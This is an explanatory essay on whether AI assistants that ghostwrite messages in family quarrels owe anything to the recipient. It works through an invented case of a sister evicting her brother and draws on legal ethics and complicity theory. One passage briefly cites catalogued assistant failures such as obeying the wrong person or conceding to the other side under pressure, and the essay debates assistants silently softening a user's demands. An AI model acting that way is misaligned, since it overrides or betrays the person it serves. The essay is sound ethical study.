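# Harms to third parties when AI assistants write messages in a user's family disputes

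## How assistants come to write messages in family disputes

People sometimes ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write messages to someone they are quarrelling with. A husband asks for an apology to his wife, a daughter for a reply to her mother, someone else for a text that ends a relationship. The user reads the draft, perhaps changes a line, and sends it as their own. Friends and greeting-card firms have long done this kind of ghostwriting. An assistant does it in seconds, at any hour, and the recipient usually doesn't know that one was used.

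The relative who receives the message has not told the assistant their side of the quarrel, and the message may hurt them. This raises the question of whether the assistant should weigh only the user's interests when it writes, or also the recipient's.

### Maya and Daniel

In an invented case, Maya shares her flat with her brother Daniel. Six weeks ago he left hospital after a psychotic episode, in which a person loses contact with reality, for instance by hearing voices or holding fixed false beliefs. He owes rent and does no housework. Maya types all of this into an assistant and asks for a message telling Daniel that he is lazy and selfish and must leave by Friday.

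The assistant could polish her words:

> Daniel, I've had enough. You are lazy and selfish, you don't pay your rent and you don't lift a finger in this flat. I have carried you for long enough. I want you out by Friday.

It could write a firm draft that deals with the rent and the deadline and nothing else:

> Daniel, you still owe your share of the rent and I can't go on covering it. I need you to move out by Friday. Please tell me how you plan to pay what you owe.

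Or it could write a draft that starts with an invitation to talk:

> Daniel, I'm worried about the rent and worn out from doing the housework alone. Can we sit down tonight and talk about it? I'd like to hear how things are for you. If we can't find a way to make this work, I'll need you to move out by Friday.

The firm draft drops the insult and keeps the demand. The talk-first draft changes the demand, because Friday now depends on the outcome of a conversation Maya did not ask for. The polished draft also departs from her wishes, because the assistant added the line "I have carried you for long enough," which is sharper than anything she typed.

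All three drafts are based on a single account of the household. The assistant does not know whether Daniel is well enough to work, where he would sleep on Friday night, what he and Maya agreed about rent, or whether she has reason to be afraid of him.

### Who is who

Maya is the user, who asks for the message and sends it, and Daniel is the recipient. Maya is also the assistant's principal, a term from the theory of delegation for someone whose instructions and aims an agent is supposed to act on. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the principal from the non-user, who does not operate the assistant but is implicated in what it does, either because it handles information about them or because its output reaches them. Daniel is a non-user for both reasons.

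Researchers call this kind of exchange AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) gives the usual definition, which is communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach a communicative or interpersonal goal. The paper predates ChatGPT and uses modest examples, such as Gmail's suggested replies and a browser extension that flags the word "sorry", but its definition also covers Maya's request. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) counts drafting a message in ChatGPT as AI-mediated communication. The definition excludes talking to a chatbot that represents nobody, so it would not apply if Maya only let off steam to the assistant and sent nothing.

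Hancock and colleagues also list dimensions on which such systems vary. Magnitude is how much the AI changes, from a corrected spelling to an entire message. Autonomy is how far it acts without the sender's supervision. Maya's assistant has almost none, since she reads the draft and presses send. Role orientation is which side the tool works for. The optimisation goal, which is the result the AI tunes the message to achieve, matters most in a quarrel. A message tuned to get Daniel out by Friday will read differently from one tuned to keep brother and sister on speaking terms, and Maya may not have decided which she wants.

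### How people use assistants this way

Most of the evidence on how assistants come to write messages in family disputes comes from anecdotes and interviews. Anthropic has counted how often people ask its assistant Claude about relationships, but a request for guidance may not lead to a message.

ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a box that the artist Olivia Tai set up in a San Francisco park, with a sign inviting passers-by to confess an "AI secret". Some had used AI to write a breakup text or every text to a boyfriend. One wrote: "I used AI to win an argument. Lol, not proud, but I won." Tai has since put the box out at least a dozen more times, in three parts of the United States. People who stop at a confession box are not a representative sample, so their confessions show little more than that the practice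 exists and that some users feel sheepish about it.

The same story reports experiments by Danielle Hass, a professor at Kennesaw State University, who gave people short written scenarios and asked how they would feel about using AI for a personal message. People who had used AI before felt as guilty as those who had not, and the guilt came from a sense of being dishonest. Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB suggests not using AI for a message if you would be uncomfortable telling your partner that AI wrote it. This rule addresses concealment but does little to address the message's content. Maya could be comfortable telling Daniel that an assistant worded the firm draft, and he would still have to find somewhere to live. Tai and Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, think some uses may be warranted, such as helping people with dyslexia or couples who share no native language.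 A blanket refusal to ghostwrite would deny them that help too.

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied 131 public items about AI in romantic communication from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and press features. Sixty-two were first-person accounts by users, and 26 came from partners who had received the messages. The most common reason users gave was that they knew what they felt but couldn't put it into words. Several wanted to hurt their partner less, so they asked the assistant whether an angry draft was too cold or too harsh.

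Wang and Luppi call this arrangement a covert triad. Two people appear to be talking, but an AI also shapes what is said, and only one of them knows. On their account, the AI becomes a third party when it interprets the partner and the situation and proposes what to say and why, but not when it only fixes spelling. By that test, the assistant intrudes most in the gentlest of Maya's drafts, because that draft relies on its judgment of what the siblings need. The study does not show how common any of this is. Its search terms were geared towards problems ("boyfriend using AI to text me"), so it probably over-represents secret and contested use, and it covers couples, not siblings.

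Some users ask an assistant for advice on what to do rather than for wording. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, who had asked an AI how to handle someone, such as whether to apologise after an argument or stand their ground. They liked that it never got impatient and that they owed nobody a favour for asking. Many had turned to it only when they had run out of other ideas, which suggests that people consult assistants in a good share of the harder quarrels. Most also said that friends and family simply back you, whereas the AI is a neutral third party. But an assistant that has heard only one side is not neutral in the way a mediator is, even if its tone is balanced.

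### Why assistants are built around one person

When Maya types her request, software arranges the conversation into a template before the model processes it. The standard template labels the developer's instructions "system", the human's messages "user", and the model's replies "assistant". Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that even when several people talk to one assistant, the interfaces they evaluated put everyone's words in the single user role, with a name in front of each contribution. A template could instead give each person a separate role, which would help flatmates who share an assistant but not Daniel, because he types nothing and appears only in Maya's message.

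Training pushes in the same direction. In the usual method, people compare alternative answers to a request, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that score well. Chen and colleagues note that this commonly reduces the feedback to a single objective and does not distinguish between people with different aims. Yang and colleagues formalize the difficulty by giving each person *i* a utility function *u<sub>i</sub>*, which measures how well an outcome serves that person's preferences and goals. An assistant with one user has one function to raise, but with *N* users there are *N* functions, and an action that raises one may lower another. If a rater takes Maya's side and picks the draft that serves her best, that choice provides information about Maya's utility but none about Daniel's.

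The formula covers people who all use the system. Daniel does not, so it is disputed whether his utility should be included at all. Because Maya mentioned the hospital, a capable model can still work out how "lazy and selfish" might affect someone who left it six weeks ago. But neither the template nor the score includes anything that represents him.

Chen and colleagues use the term "single-user assumption" for this organisation of information and authority around a primary user. Their September 2026 paper is a scoping review, which maps what a field has studied without pooling the results into one estimate. They searched five research databases for work published since January 2022 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, assessed 237 papers in full and kept 48, then added ten through Google Scholar and by following citations. To be included,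 a paper had to involve an assistant organised around one person, at least one other person, and a traceable risk arising from that combination. The literature is very young, with 38 of the 58 papers dating from 2026.

The reviewers extracted 118 distinct risks from the 58 studies, and the studies' own data supported 94 of them. Nearly half of the 118 (52) concern information passing from one person's sphere into another's. Only eight concern social disruption, such as conflict, embarrassment or a damaged reputation, and only six arose in households and families.

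The review treats people who don't use the assistant mostly as sources of information. An agent with access to someone's email, messages and calendar can piece together sensitive facts about a friend or relative. Microphones and cameras pick up whoever is nearby. The safeguards that researchers have tested for bystanders filter out other voices or crop the camera image during recording, so they don't protect a man whose sister has typed a complaint about him.

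Daniel is hard to place in the review's scheme. He fits its definition of a non-user exactly, but its tally counts recipients of assistant-mediated messages (41 of 123 entries for the people affected) under direct involvement, a heading meant for those who intentionally use or address the assistant. Most of the catalogue also consists of malfunctions, such as the assistant leaking a secret, confusing two speakers, or obeying the wrong person. Another listed failure is an agent that lets its principal down by making concessions to the other side under pressure. The polished draft involves no malfunction, and Daniel may be worse off because the assistant did what Maya asked.

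Chen and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often things go wrong in practice. They also included only studies that reported a risk, so their review cannot be used to weigh the harm assistants do to third parties against any benefit to them.

### Harm and wrong

Harming Daniel means making him worse off, while wronging him means breaching a duty that someone owes him. The two often happen together, so they are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about ghostwritten messages arises because some people are thinking of harms and others of wrongs.

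A person can be harmed without being wronged. Lazar's *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives the example of ending a relationship. This can devastate the other person, but nobody has a right to be loved, and the freedom to leave is a vital part of running one's own life. The firm draft may be a similar case, because if Maya is entitled to ask Daniel to move out, he can lose his home without anyone having wronged him.

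Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be wronged without being harmed. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses a case from Arthur Ripstein in which a man lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed in clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as it was. You are no worse off, but he has still wronged you. Healey favours the explanation that your interests in privacy and autonomy entitle you to expect people to stay out, and that a person who ignores that expectation wrongs you even if it does you no harm that day. Lazar argues instead that if there is a right against harmless trespass, it must rest on an interest in controlling your own property, which the napper has set back. He also doubts that insults generally violate rights, and thinks that where they do, it is because people have an interest in not being insulted.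 So it is not obvious that "lazy and selfish" wrongs Daniel just by being rude, though the case that it does is stronger if the words are also false.

Lazar adds two conditions relevant to the case of the flat. First, a person who consents to being hit, as a boxer does, waives the right not to be hit, but Daniel has not waived any right. Second, someone who could not reasonably have foreseen the damage has not breached a duty. Maya mentioned the hospital stay in her request, so that excuse is weak for her and for whoever is responsible for the assistant.

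### What a recipient can lose

The most obvious harm from a nasty text is distress, which most people get over. The harm may be greater for someone recovering from psychosis. Psychiatrists have long studied whether relatives' criticism, one part of what they call expressed emotion, contributes to relapse.

A recipient can also be mistaken about who wrote the message. Hancock and colleagues observed that senders commonly do not disclose AI involvement, and that people might find the same help acceptable in business but deceptive between romantic partners. A wife in Wang and Luppi's material learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. If she had never found out, her position would have been close to that of the householder with the napping stranger. The degree of deception depends on the draft. Maya does feel the contempt in the polished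 version, but she may not feel the patience in the talk-first version, and Daniel could answer it believing that his sister wants to listen.

Maya's description of Daniel may also be wrong. People often have little energy or motivation after a psychotic episode, and some medication makes them drowsy, so what looks like laziness may be something else. The assistant cannot check this, but it can make the accusation more fluent and more final than Maya would have managed alone. Daniel can argue with his sister afterwards, but he cannot correct the account the assistant worked from.

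Daniel may lose the relationship and, in this case, the home that comes with it. Maya was angry before she opened the app and might have written something worse herself, so it would be unfair to blame the draft for all of this. The assistant's share is the difference between what she sends with its help and what she would otherwise have sent or said, which could hurt Daniel or help him.

By the time any draft appears on her screen, Daniel's stay in a psychiatric ward has gone into a company's system without his agreement, so his privacy is compromised even if she sends nothing. Some users notice this. Wang and Luppi cite an interviewee in an earlier study who balked at pasting a partner's messages into an AI because "it's also their texts".

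## The view that the assistant should serve only the user

On the simplest view, weighing Daniel's interests is Maya's job, not the assistant's. The assistant should help her say what she wants, and she should decide whether to send it. People who hold this view can still care about Daniel. They think his sister is the right person to consider him, and that an assistant built to do so for her takes over her decision.

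### The argument from the user's autonomy

On this view, the message is Maya's speech. Adults decide for themselves what to say to their families, even when outsiders would find it harsh, and an assistant that softens her text for Daniel's sake changes what she tells him. The talk-first draft changes it the most. It offers to listen, and if Maya doesn't mean that, Daniel might turn down a friend's spare room because he believes Friday is still open to discussion.

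Maya also knows the family, while the assistant has only a few sentences from her. She may have asked gently four times already, or know that Daniel ignores anything short of an ultimatum. But this supports the view less than it seems to, because the person who knows most about a quarrel is usually involved in it, and knowing Daniel well doesn't stop Maya from being unfair to him when she is angry. The assistant's limited knowledge is also a reason for it not to make her accusation stronger than she did.

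Defenders of this view also argue that the company behind the assistant has little to answer for, because Maya is a competent adult who reads the draft and sends it herself. Maya is responsible for what she sends, but that does not remove the company's responsibility. A friend who helps word a cruel letter is partly responsible for it, even though someone else signed it.

The argument about trust is harder to answer. Many users in Wang and Luppi's study wanted words they couldn't find themselves. A confident writer can change softened text back, but someone with dyslexia, or writing in a second language, may not notice that "you must leave" has become "it might be best if you found somewhere else", and so loses control of the message. Someone who has always lost arguments to a more articulate brother also needs a loyal helper, as do abused users who need a message that isn't softened. This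 argument is strongest against silent editing, though. Maya would still control her message if the assistant told her it had left out "lazy and selfish" and offered to put the words back.

Finally, the law already forbids threats and harassment, and on this view a technology company has no business setting stricter limits. But the law permits a lot of cruelty. In England and Wales, for instance, harassment of one person under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions, and a single text calling your brother lazy and selfish breaks no law. Defenders can reply that legislators allow this on purpose, because nobody wants the police supervising family arguments. That is a good reason not to punish Maya but a weaker reason to help her, since she can still type the insult herself if an assistant declines to write it.

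### The lawyer as a model

Lawyers already work for one side of a dispute, often harming the other, and most people accept this. Legal ethicists call the usual account of their role the standard conception. Luban, in *Misplaced Fidelity*, breaks it into three principles. Partisanship means doing what the law allows to advance the client's ends. Neutrality means working just as hard for those ends whatever your moral opinion of them. Non-accountability means that nobody may morally blame you for helping if the ends and means are lawful. On this account, if a client owes money but the creditor sued a week too late, the lawyer should plead the time limit and can do so with a clear conscience.

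Under the standard conception, the assistant would write Maya whatever message gets Daniel out by Friday, without asking whether he ought to go, and neither the assistant nor its maker would be at fault if he suffered as a result.

Charles Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, gave this role its best-known moral defence in "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976). He asked how a decent person could spend a working life favouring some people's interests over those of others who may need or deserve more. He argued from ordinary friendship that morality doesn't require people to care equally about everyone, and that part of being free is choosing whom to care about in particular. A lawyer takes on a client's interests as a friend would, but only in dealings with the law. Fried called such a lawyer a "special purpose friend", as Kennedy (2025) recalls in *Charles Fried as Friend*. Fried added that the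 law has become too complicated for most people to use alone, so without such a friend they would have rights they couldn't exercise. On this view, the lawyer's partiality is good in itself.

Much of this argument also applies to AI assistants. Maya may struggle to find the right words, much as a defendant struggles to understand the law, and a helper that takes her side lets her use a freedom she would otherwise have only in theory. But friends choose each other, while an assistant serves whoever opens the app. Friends also question each other's decisions. Someone who cared about Maya and knew that Daniel had left hospital six weeks ago would probably ask whether she was sure before helping her with the text.

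Fried also limited what a lawyer may do for a client. In his view, a lawyer may use the rules to reach an unjust result, as with the late lawsuit, because the legal system, not the lawyer, is responsible for that injustice. But he counted lying to someone or humiliating a witness as personal wrongs, which the lawyer commits face to face and which no client can authorise. Writing "You are lazy and selfish" in a message looks more like a personal wrong than a use of the rules.

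### What lawyers owe to outsiders

Two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which US states adapt into binding rules for their lawyers, protect people who aren't clients. Rule 4.1, reproduced in LawShelf's *Negotiator's Duties to Others*, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. It also requires them to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids it. *Rule 4.4* bars lawyers from using means with no "substantial purpose" other than to embarrass, delay or burden a third person.

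Neither rule requires a lawyer to protect the other side's interests. A comment to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Rule 4-4* (1985) states that lawyers must be truthful but generally have no duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts. The comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* (2006) goes further and requires a lawyer to put the client's interests above other people's, but does not allow the lawyer to disregard their rights. For example, it states that a lawyer may not act "only to harass or maliciously injure another". The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* permits aggressive advocacy if it is lawful.

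Under these rules the firm draft is plainly acceptable. A lawyer could write it even if Daniel had nowhere to go. Whether the polished draft is acceptable is less clear. As a whole it has a substantial purpose, to get the rent paid and Daniel out. But the rule is about means, and calling him "lazy and selfish" adds nothing to what the deadline already does towards either aim. Rule 4.1 protects Daniel less. If Maya's account of the housework is unfair, a lawyer who believed her and repeated it would not have *knowingly* said anything false.

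Lawyers who handle family disputes accept tighter limits than these. The Florida Bar's *Bounds of Advocacy* (2018), which sets goals above the binding minimum, notes that some clients want a lawyer who reflects the "highly emotional, vengeful relationship between the parties". It says the lawyer must decline and explain why. It also says that letters should contain only the necessary facts, allegations and conclusions, and that purely derogatory statements "serve no purpose and must be avoided". The Law Society of British Columbia's *Common-sense guidelines for family law lawyers* ask lawyers not to use inflammatory language or over-identify with their clients, and to encourage clients to avoid such language too. In England and Wales, the Law Society's *Family Law Protocol* endorses a code that commits lawyers to resolving disputes in a way that preserves people's dignity, and the Solicitors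 Regulation Authority's *Warning notice* lists abusive comments to people without a lawyer among the conduct that concerns the regulator. The notice covers emails and texts as well as letters.

So the people whose job most resembles the assistant's would write something close to the firm draft, which weakens any defence of the polished draft that cites lawyers.

A defender can point out that much of the reasoning behind these limits concerns the client's own interests. The Florida Bar notes that those interests may include the well-being of children and future relations with a former spouse. Resolution, the English association of family lawyers whose code the Law Society endorses, warns that inflammatory letters can damage the client's case and the writer's reputation. An assistant that served only Maya could advise her against the insult for the same reason, since sending it may make Daniel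 more stubborn. If she still wanted the insult after hearing this, the assistant would put it back in the message, whereas the Florida Bar asks a lawyer to refuse.

The Florida guidance does not treat civility as disloyalty, either. It also tells lawyers not to let personal, moral or religious beliefs diminish their loyalty or override the client's right to choose objectives. In Maya's case, she would decide whether Daniel must leave, and the lawyer would control only how to tell him. *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* describes many doctrines that limit zealous advocacy to protect non-clients or the public, and considers whether such limits are built into the lawyer's duty of loyalty. If they are, the duty to serve the client has never quite been a duty to serve only the client.

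### Wasserstrom's and Luban's objections

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom attacked the standard conception in "Lawyers as Professionals" (1975), an argument set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Session 25*. He called the lawyer's conduct "role-differentiated", meaning that the role makes it proper to put aside moral considerations that would otherwise be important or even decisive. Parents do this too when they favour their own children over needier ones. But a role can turn its holder into an "amoral technician" whose skills are available for any legal purpose. Wasserstrom therefore put the burden of proof on those who defend the role. They cannot just point to what lawyers do, but must show, from outside the role, that the world is better for having people who behave that way.

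Wasserstrom thought this defence of serving only the client succeeds for criminal trials. The accused may lose their liberty, the state has vast resources, and there is reason to doubt that punishment is right even for the guilty, so it makes sense for one person to make the best case for the accused regardless of the merits. The defence looks much weaker elsewhere. One of his examples is a parent who wants a will that disinherits her children because they are anti-war activists. She faces no prosecution, and she is using a professional's skill to do something harsh to her own family.

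Maya's request is more like the will than the criminal trial. Daniel is more like the accused than anyone else in the flat, because he may lose his home and has nobody to argue his case.

Defenders of the standard conception reply that lawyers who acted on their own views of what the law should permit would replace democracy with "an oligarchy of lawyers", a phrase quoted in the handout. The worry is, if anything, more serious for assistants, because clients can choose among lawyers who disagree with one another, whereas a few companies could influence the tone of a great many family quarrels. This is a good argument against assistants deciding who should live with whom, but a much weaker one for helping users write insults, since few people would say that democracy entitles them to that help.

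Wasserstrom's second complaint, which favours the user, is that professionals tend to treat clients paternalistically, as if expertise in one thing made them the best judges of everything else in the client's life. An assistant's skill at writing clear paragraphs gives it no authority on whether Maya can bear to live with her brother for another month, so the talk-first draft, which changes the demand, is open to the same complaint.

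Monroe Freedman, a law professor who defended zealous advocacy, replied to Wasserstrom in *Personal Responsibility in a Professional System*. Freedman agreed that lawyers make moral choices, but thought they do so mainly when deciding whether to take a client. In his view, a lawyer who has taken the case may argue with the client about what is right, but should then help carry out the client's decision. Most of this also suits an assistant, which can raise Daniel's illness with Maya before it writes anything. But an assistant does not choose its users, so any moral screening of the kind Freedman relied on has to happen request by request.

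In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban objects that "it's my job" excuses an act only if a duty of the role requires the act, the duty is essential to the role, the role is essential to an institution, and the institution does enough good to be worth having. The strength of the excuse therefore depends on how well the institution can be justified. Luban argues that the adversary system, in which two partisan lawyers contend before a neutral judge, has a rather weak justification outside criminal defence, which is that it is about as good as the alternatives and would be hard to replace. That can excuse small moral infractions but not serious wrongs to other people.

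### A quarrel without a court

The link to an institution is the hardest part of Luban's chain to build for Maya's assistant. A lawyer's one-sidedness is tolerable partly because other people can check it. The other side may have counsel, a judge or jury hears both accounts, and a regulator can punish a lawyer who lies. If Maya's lawyer called Daniel a freeloader in court, Daniel's lawyer could produce the discharge letter. No such hearing takes place in the flat, and Daniel has no disciplinary body to report the assistant to.

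Lawyers in court also have a different audience from Maya's assistant. They address a judge, who has no stake in the matter and has heard many arguments. The assistant's text goes to Daniel, who is both Maya's opponent and the only audience, so anything that makes it more forceful affects the person it is about.

Defenders might correctly answer that lawyers also negotiate and write demand letters, and that most of this work never reaches a courtroom. But lawyers write these letters knowing that a court could later read them, and the rules on truthfulness and abuse still apply. The comparison is therefore strongest where outsiders already have some protection.

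### When both sides have an assistant

A better reply is that Daniel can answer his sister using the same apps. If he pastes in her text and asks for a response, he'll get one as fluent as hers, from an assistant as partial to him as Maya's is to her. On this view, nobody needs to represent Daniel in Maya's conversation.

The view that the assistant should serve only the user is persuasive when the two people are roughly equal, or when the recipient is better at arguing. A teenager writing to a domineering father gains more from help than the father does. It would be wrong to weaken the teenager's draft out of concern for a father who has long won the family's arguments.

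This works less well for Daniel. He has to be well enough to write back, and he has to think of using an assistant, which he has less reason to do if he doesn't know that Maya used one. He also replies only after reading her message, so if reading it is what harms him, a good reply doesn't undo that. And Maya's advantage in this dispute comes from apparently deciding who lives in the flat, not from how well she writes, so Daniel would still be without a home even if he wrote as well as she did.

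Even when two siblings are equals, giving each a partisan assistant doesn't make the process fair unless someone hears them both. Suppose a sharper message gains the sender a little, whatever the other person sends, but two sharp messages leave both siblings worse off than two plain ones. Each then has a reason to ask for the sharp draft, and they end up in a worse quarrel than either wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Family arguments may or may not have this structure, and some surely don't, since a sharp text often backfires. But where they do, giving each side a loyal assistant makes things worse.

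The arrangement would also seem odd to lawyers, because the Florida Bar says that one lawyer must not represent both parties in a family matter, even if neither wants separate representation. If Maya and Daniel use the same assistant, a single system writes messages for both sides of their dispute. Keeping the two conversations entirely separate would prevent it from leaking secrets. But it would then never combine the two accounts, even though it is the only participant in a position to notice that both siblings are exhausted and frightened.

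### Scribes, secretaries and word processors

A defender of this view may compare the assistant to a scribe or secretary instead of a lawyer. In many countries, letter-writers in markets and outside post offices have taken down letters for people who couldn't write, and secretaries type what their employers dictate. The defender may also compare the assistant to a word processor, since few people would say that Microsoft has wronged Daniel if his sister uses Word to write him an insulting message.

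The word processor is the least useful of these comparisons because it doesn't interpret the text it handles, whereas an assistant can't draft anything without interpreting what Maya has told it. A scribe or a secretary does understand the letter, but we excuse them, mostly, because they add nothing to it.

Wasserstrom observed that a doctor can treat a patient without speaking for them, whereas a lawyer "directly says and affirms things", in a passage quoted by the University of Arkansas' *Lawyer Distinguished From Other Professionals*. A lawyer can therefore be accused of hypocrisy, since she may be arguing for a cause she doesn't believe in. A scribe avoids this charge because the words belong to someone else. The assistant partly avoids it too, because its draft goes out in Maya's name, but it also does much of the composing, which is the advocate's work.

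So at what point does the help stop being transcription? A scribe could put Maya's complaints in order and fix the spelling:

> Daniel, you are lazy and selfish. You owe rent and you do no housework. You must leave by Friday.

In the polished draft, "does no housework" has become "you don't lift a finger in this flat". The claim is the same but more scornful, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an assistant writing for the user may make that change. The added "I have carried you for long enough" goes too far because it is a new reproach. If the assistant also wrote that their parents would be ashamed of him, it would give her a way to hurt him that she hadn't thought of. A workable test is whether the message contains a claim, a reason or an insult that the user did not provide.

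Defenders of this view answer that Maya adopts the line by sending it, as a politician adopts a speechwriter's phrase. The words do seem to become hers, so she can't later tell Daniel that the computer said it. But the speechwriter still wrote the phrase, and if it was slander, we would blame both of them. Adoption also counts for less if people accept fluent drafts without scrutiny, or if the draft changes what they think. Experiments could test whether either happens.

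Neither the scribe's role nor the lawyer's justifies an assistant in serving only the user when it drafts a message. A scribe is excused from blame only if he adds nothing, and an assistant that composes a polished draft does add something. A lawyer may add arguments the client never thought of, but accepts duties to outsiders in return.

### What Maya would get

On the scribe's version, the assistant gives Maya the three blunt sentences above, including the insult. On the advocate's version, it gives her whatever best serves her aims, which might well be the firm draft, perhaps with a warning that calling Daniel names could make him harder to move. In either case she can overrule the assistant. She would get the talk-first draft only if she asked for it or chose it when the assistant offered it as an alternative. Daniel's recent psychosis would matter only so far as it affected Maya, for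 instance because she would regret the text if he became ill again.

The view that the assistant should serve only the user is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. It stops the assistant from inventing affection that Maya didn't express, and it keeps a company from managing her family life. How well it works in practice depends on four factual assumptions. The first is that Maya already knows what she wants, and the assistant puts it into words without changing it much. The second is that her account of Daniel is reasonably accurate, or at least no worse than what the assistant could work out itself. The third is that Daniel can receive a harsh message and answer it without lasting harm, which may be difficult for a man six weeks out of hospital. The fourth is that the people who most need help with words would lose trust in an assistant that openly told them when it was leaving out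 an insult. That is possible, but nothing in family lawyers' experience suggests that clients leave them for doing this.

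## The view that the assistant serves the user but must not wrong the recipient

On another view, Maya decides what she wants from her brother, including whether he should go, and the assistant writes for her, not for him. But she owes Daniel some duties however angry she is, and on this view the assistant shouldn't help her breach them.

Five of these duties matter most in a family message. Maya shouldn't deceive Daniel, for instance by telling him the landlord wants him out when the landlord has said nothing. She shouldn't threaten him, for instance by saying she will tell the hospital he is ill again if he stays. She shouldn't manipulate him, most cruelly by playing on a false belief left over from his psychosis, such as a fear that the neighbours are watching him. She shouldn't degrade him by mocking his illness. And she shouldn't expose him by copying the whole family on a message that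 mentions the ward.

An assistant that served only Maya might warn her against all of this because it could backfire, and she could overrule the warning. On this view she can't, because she owes these duties to Daniel and only he could release her from them.

This view requires nothing more of the assistant, which needn't argue for an extra week, find out where Daniel would sleep, or soften the deadline. Similarly, an estate agent working for a seller must not lie about damp in the house but doesn't have to tell the buyer that the price is too high.

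Most of the wrongs on this list would be Maya's, since she sends the message. Defenders of the view therefore need to explain why a helper who only supplies the wording shares responsibility for them.

### How a helper comes to share in a wrong

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give such an account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières. One of the book's main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, where organisers of the killing controlled the camps and lived off the aid. The aid workers wanted no part in genocide, but they knew they were feeding and treating people who had carried it out.

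Lepora and Goodin put the blame for complicity roughly like this:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. *B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the help contributed to it, and *S* is how far the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, but it shows how the factors combine. Because *B* multiplies the rest of the first bracket, helping with something that isn't wrong adds no blame there, however much the help contributed. Shared purpose sits outside that bracket, so a helper who wants the wrong to happen is to blame even if the help made little difference. A helper can also be to blame for knowingly contributing to a wrong they don't want. Lepora and Goodin also allow that helping may be right overall despite the blame, as it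 may be for a doctor who stays in the camp.

The formula comes from writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether software can deserve blame. It is simpler to apply the formula to the company that trains the assistant, or to use it as a standard for how an assistant should behave.

If the polished message wrongs Daniel, it does so through its words, many of which the assistant chose. Maya only has to read the draft and press send for it to reach him. But the assistant's contribution also depends on how much she needed the help. Someone who writes easily could have insulted her brother unaided. Not being able to find the words was the most common reason users gave in Wang and Luppi's study, and for those users the assistant may be essential. The users with the best claim to help are therefore also the ones whose wrongs the assistant would contribute to most, so a company worried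 about blame might be most cautious with the people it should serve best. It seems fairer to set the same limits for everyone.

Lepora and Goodin separate knowing that you are contributing to something from knowing that it is wrong. Maya asks for a message to send, so the draft will clearly contribute. Whether the message wrongs Daniel is harder to tell. If she had agreed that he would pay nothing until he was well, the demand for rent is unfair, but nothing she typed would show it. She did mention the hospital stay, so ignorance is a poor excuse for a draft that calls him lazy. The company also knows that some of the family messages its product writes will almost certainly deceive or threaten someone, even if nobody can say which. That is a reason for it to have general rules and not to rely on spotting each case.

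An assistant bears no grudge against Daniel, but it can still act on a purpose supplied by the user. If Maya types "make it hurt", a draft written to do that serves her purpose as well as a malicious friend's would, whatever goes on inside the model. Her actual request seems aimed at getting the rent paid and the flat back, and a helper does nothing wrong by sharing that aim.

### "She would have sent it anyway"

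The excuse that Maya would have written the insult herself, so the assistant changed nothing, is true less often than it sounds. Someone who has to find the words may give up halfway or think better of it in the morning, and an assistant that produces a finished text in seconds removes that delay. The excuse also doesn't apply to the reproach that the assistant added, because Maya would not have written it.

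Lepora and Goodin would still assign the helper some blame even if the user would certainly have sent the same words without help. They count help as a contribution if it could have been essential to some way of committing the wrong, even if the wrong would have happened anyway. Otherwise, if two people each offered a burglar a ladder, the one whose ladder he used could escape blame by pointing out that he could have used the other.

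The excuse works better as a reason to help. If Maya is going to send something tonight and the assistant refuses to help, Daniel will get whatever she types in anger, and the firm draft is probably kinder than that. But this argument supports only the firm draft. The assistant can write it as quickly as the polished message, so it can avoid writing the insult without refusing to help.

### Anthropic's rules on people who aren't users

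Anthropic comes close to adopting this view in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and which it uses in training. The document lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Other people in a conversation are non-principals. Claude should still care about their wellbeing, and in a negotiation it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests.

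This passage's examples are the other parties in a translation and a negotiation, both of whom deal with Claude directly. Daniel never joins the conversation and sees only the resulting message. The duty to be considerate may well extend to him, but the passage doesn't make this clear.

Claude's constitution applies its rules on harm to people outside the conversation as well as inside it, so they cover the recipient of a message. It compares Claude to a contractor who follows the client's plans but keeps to the safety codes that protect others. That fits the view well, since a contractor doesn't trade the neighbours' safety against the client's wishes. Yet the same sentence also asks Claude to do whatever is "most beneficial" when a user's wishes conflict with a third party's wellbeing, which sounds like weighing the two. The comparison is also limited because no one has published an equivalent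 of building codes for messages in family disputes.

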